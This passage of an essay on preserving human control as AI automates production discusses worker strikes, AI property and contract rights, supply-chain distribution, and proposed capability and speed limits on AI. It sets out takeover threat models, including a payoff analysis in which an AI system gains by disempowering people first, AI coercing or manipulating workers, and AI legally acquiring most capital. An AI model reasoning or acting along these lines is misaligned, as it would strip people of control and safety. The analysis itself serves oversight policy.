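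Some workers would have much more immediate leverage than others. A power grid might fail within days if its operators and line crews stopped work, while a chip industry with large stocks of quartz could run for months without its miners.

But using this leverage would also hurt people. Suppose an economy past Cotra's parity threshold would lose 60% of its output without its workers and 80% without its AI. A general strike could do enormous damage to the AI systems. The threat would be hard to carry out, though, because if the systems shut down, people would lose 80% of production, which might include much of their food and medicine.

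Depending on human workers would also give AI systems more reason to keep people alive than to leave them in power. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still needing people for important physical tasks. They might coerce or manipulate people into doing the work, but they might not need to. Technicians at the company with the baffled board would have ordinary jobs and wages, and might keep its machines running without knowing that the directors had lost control.

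Planned Obsolescence warns against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient to put safeguards in place. While AI systems depend on people for physical work, people have a chance to correct mistakes, but they must notice a loss of control and act together before robots can replace them.

### Property and contract rights for AI

People might be safer if they could bargain with any AI systems that develop their own goals. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and bring claims in court. Their argument is about human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

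One argument for trade between people and AI systems starts from a standoff. People can switch an AI system off or change its goals, so it has a reason to disempower them first, and people have a reason to act before it does. Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 2 if they leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Trade could help by changing these payoffs.

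If enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, each gains another 2 as long as there is peace. Peace is then worth 4 and a surprise attack is still worth 3, so neither side gains by attacking first. An AI system without rights can't get this benefit, because people could take back whatever they promised it.

The result depends on how much AI gains from trade. If trade were worth only an extra 0.5 to AI, peace would be worth 2.5 and AI would again do better by attacking. Full automation would tend to shrink this gain, since AI would need less and less of what people can sell. Because of comparative advantage, AI would usually still gain something from trade, but not necessarily enough to keep the peace.

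If AI systems had property rights, they could also take over the economy legally. Suppose they own 1% of all capital, earn 50% a year and reinvest everything, while people earn the same return but consume half of what they earn. The AI systems would own half of all capital after about 25 years, or after about 190 years if the return were 5%. Kulveit and colleagues list AI systems that effectively own themselves as one way people could lose influence.

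Courts would also have to decide who held the rights. An AI system could make a million copies of itself, and a copy that signed a contract might no longer exist when payment was due.

Salib and Goldstein's argument works best for a period when AI has its own goals but still needs people. Governments could offer limited rights during that time, such as enforceable payment for particular work, without letting AI systems accumulate land and factories. AI systems would then gain less from peace than they would with full property rights, but governments would avoid handing them the economy by law. For AI with no goals of its own, the proposal would add risk without any benefit.

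### Spreading the supply chain

People could also try to stop any one government or company from controlling everything AI needs. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse propose distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. They want governments to start now, because agreements to share power may be possible only before an intelligence explosion, while nobody knows who would end up with the most power.

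The effect would depend on how governments divided the chain. If each of five countries had a complete set of mines, fabs and data centres, no country could cut off another's production, even to stop it from racing ahead. If each had only one essential stage, any of them could halt production everywhere, but so could a serious failure at any stage. With a 2% annual chance of such a failure at each stage, the chance of a stoppage would be almost 10% a year.

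Either arrangement would make it harder for one country or company to dominate, but AI systems could still gain control, since all five countries could hand their decisions to similar systems. The vetoes would also disappear once one country learned to carry out the other four stages itself.

### Limits on AI capability

A more direct way to preserve control would be to stop AI from becoming too capable for people to oversee. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that Altman and Brockman would limit even AI that shares people's goals, because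 people might be unable to control a system they can't begin to understand. The directors who can't check their AI's proposals have a mild form of this problem.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a week earlier (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

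perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed a shared measure and published his company's own loss figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) sees drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

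The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the less capable model, first.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give any word containing Z a probability of zero. Auditors would easily spot this trick, though they might miss subtler ones.

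Finally, a limit on the first stage would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this makes AI more likely to depart from what people intend, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this worry because capability could jump when a company lifted or broke the limit. They still support a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, since it would give people more time and others could improve the rules later.

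According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A well-enforced limit on the capability of each model could prevent the most extreme gap in understanding between people and AI, but it wouldn't restrict the number of copies or the jobs they do. Companies could still run every mine and fab with millions of permitted systems, and a small group could still command those systems. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a sudden jump in capability, so a limit might slow it but would not prevent it.

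### Limits on the speed of improvement

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also proposes laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would limit how quickly AI can improve its successors, to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He proposes risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies as well. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

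Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate and supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six such waits would add only 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which would give evaluators useful time to find problems. The real delay would be shorter if companies used the previous model for the same research while they waited.

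A wait of this kind could prevent a company from using a flawed model to develop its successor before anyone had tested it, but not a foreign competitor from continuing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

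Slower research would help people keep control of production only if they used the time well. Companies could keep building robots and automated fabs during each waiting period, so production might require fewer human workers by the end. Kaplan would track models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. To help people keep control of production, governments would also need to track how many workers the mines, fabs and power stations still require.
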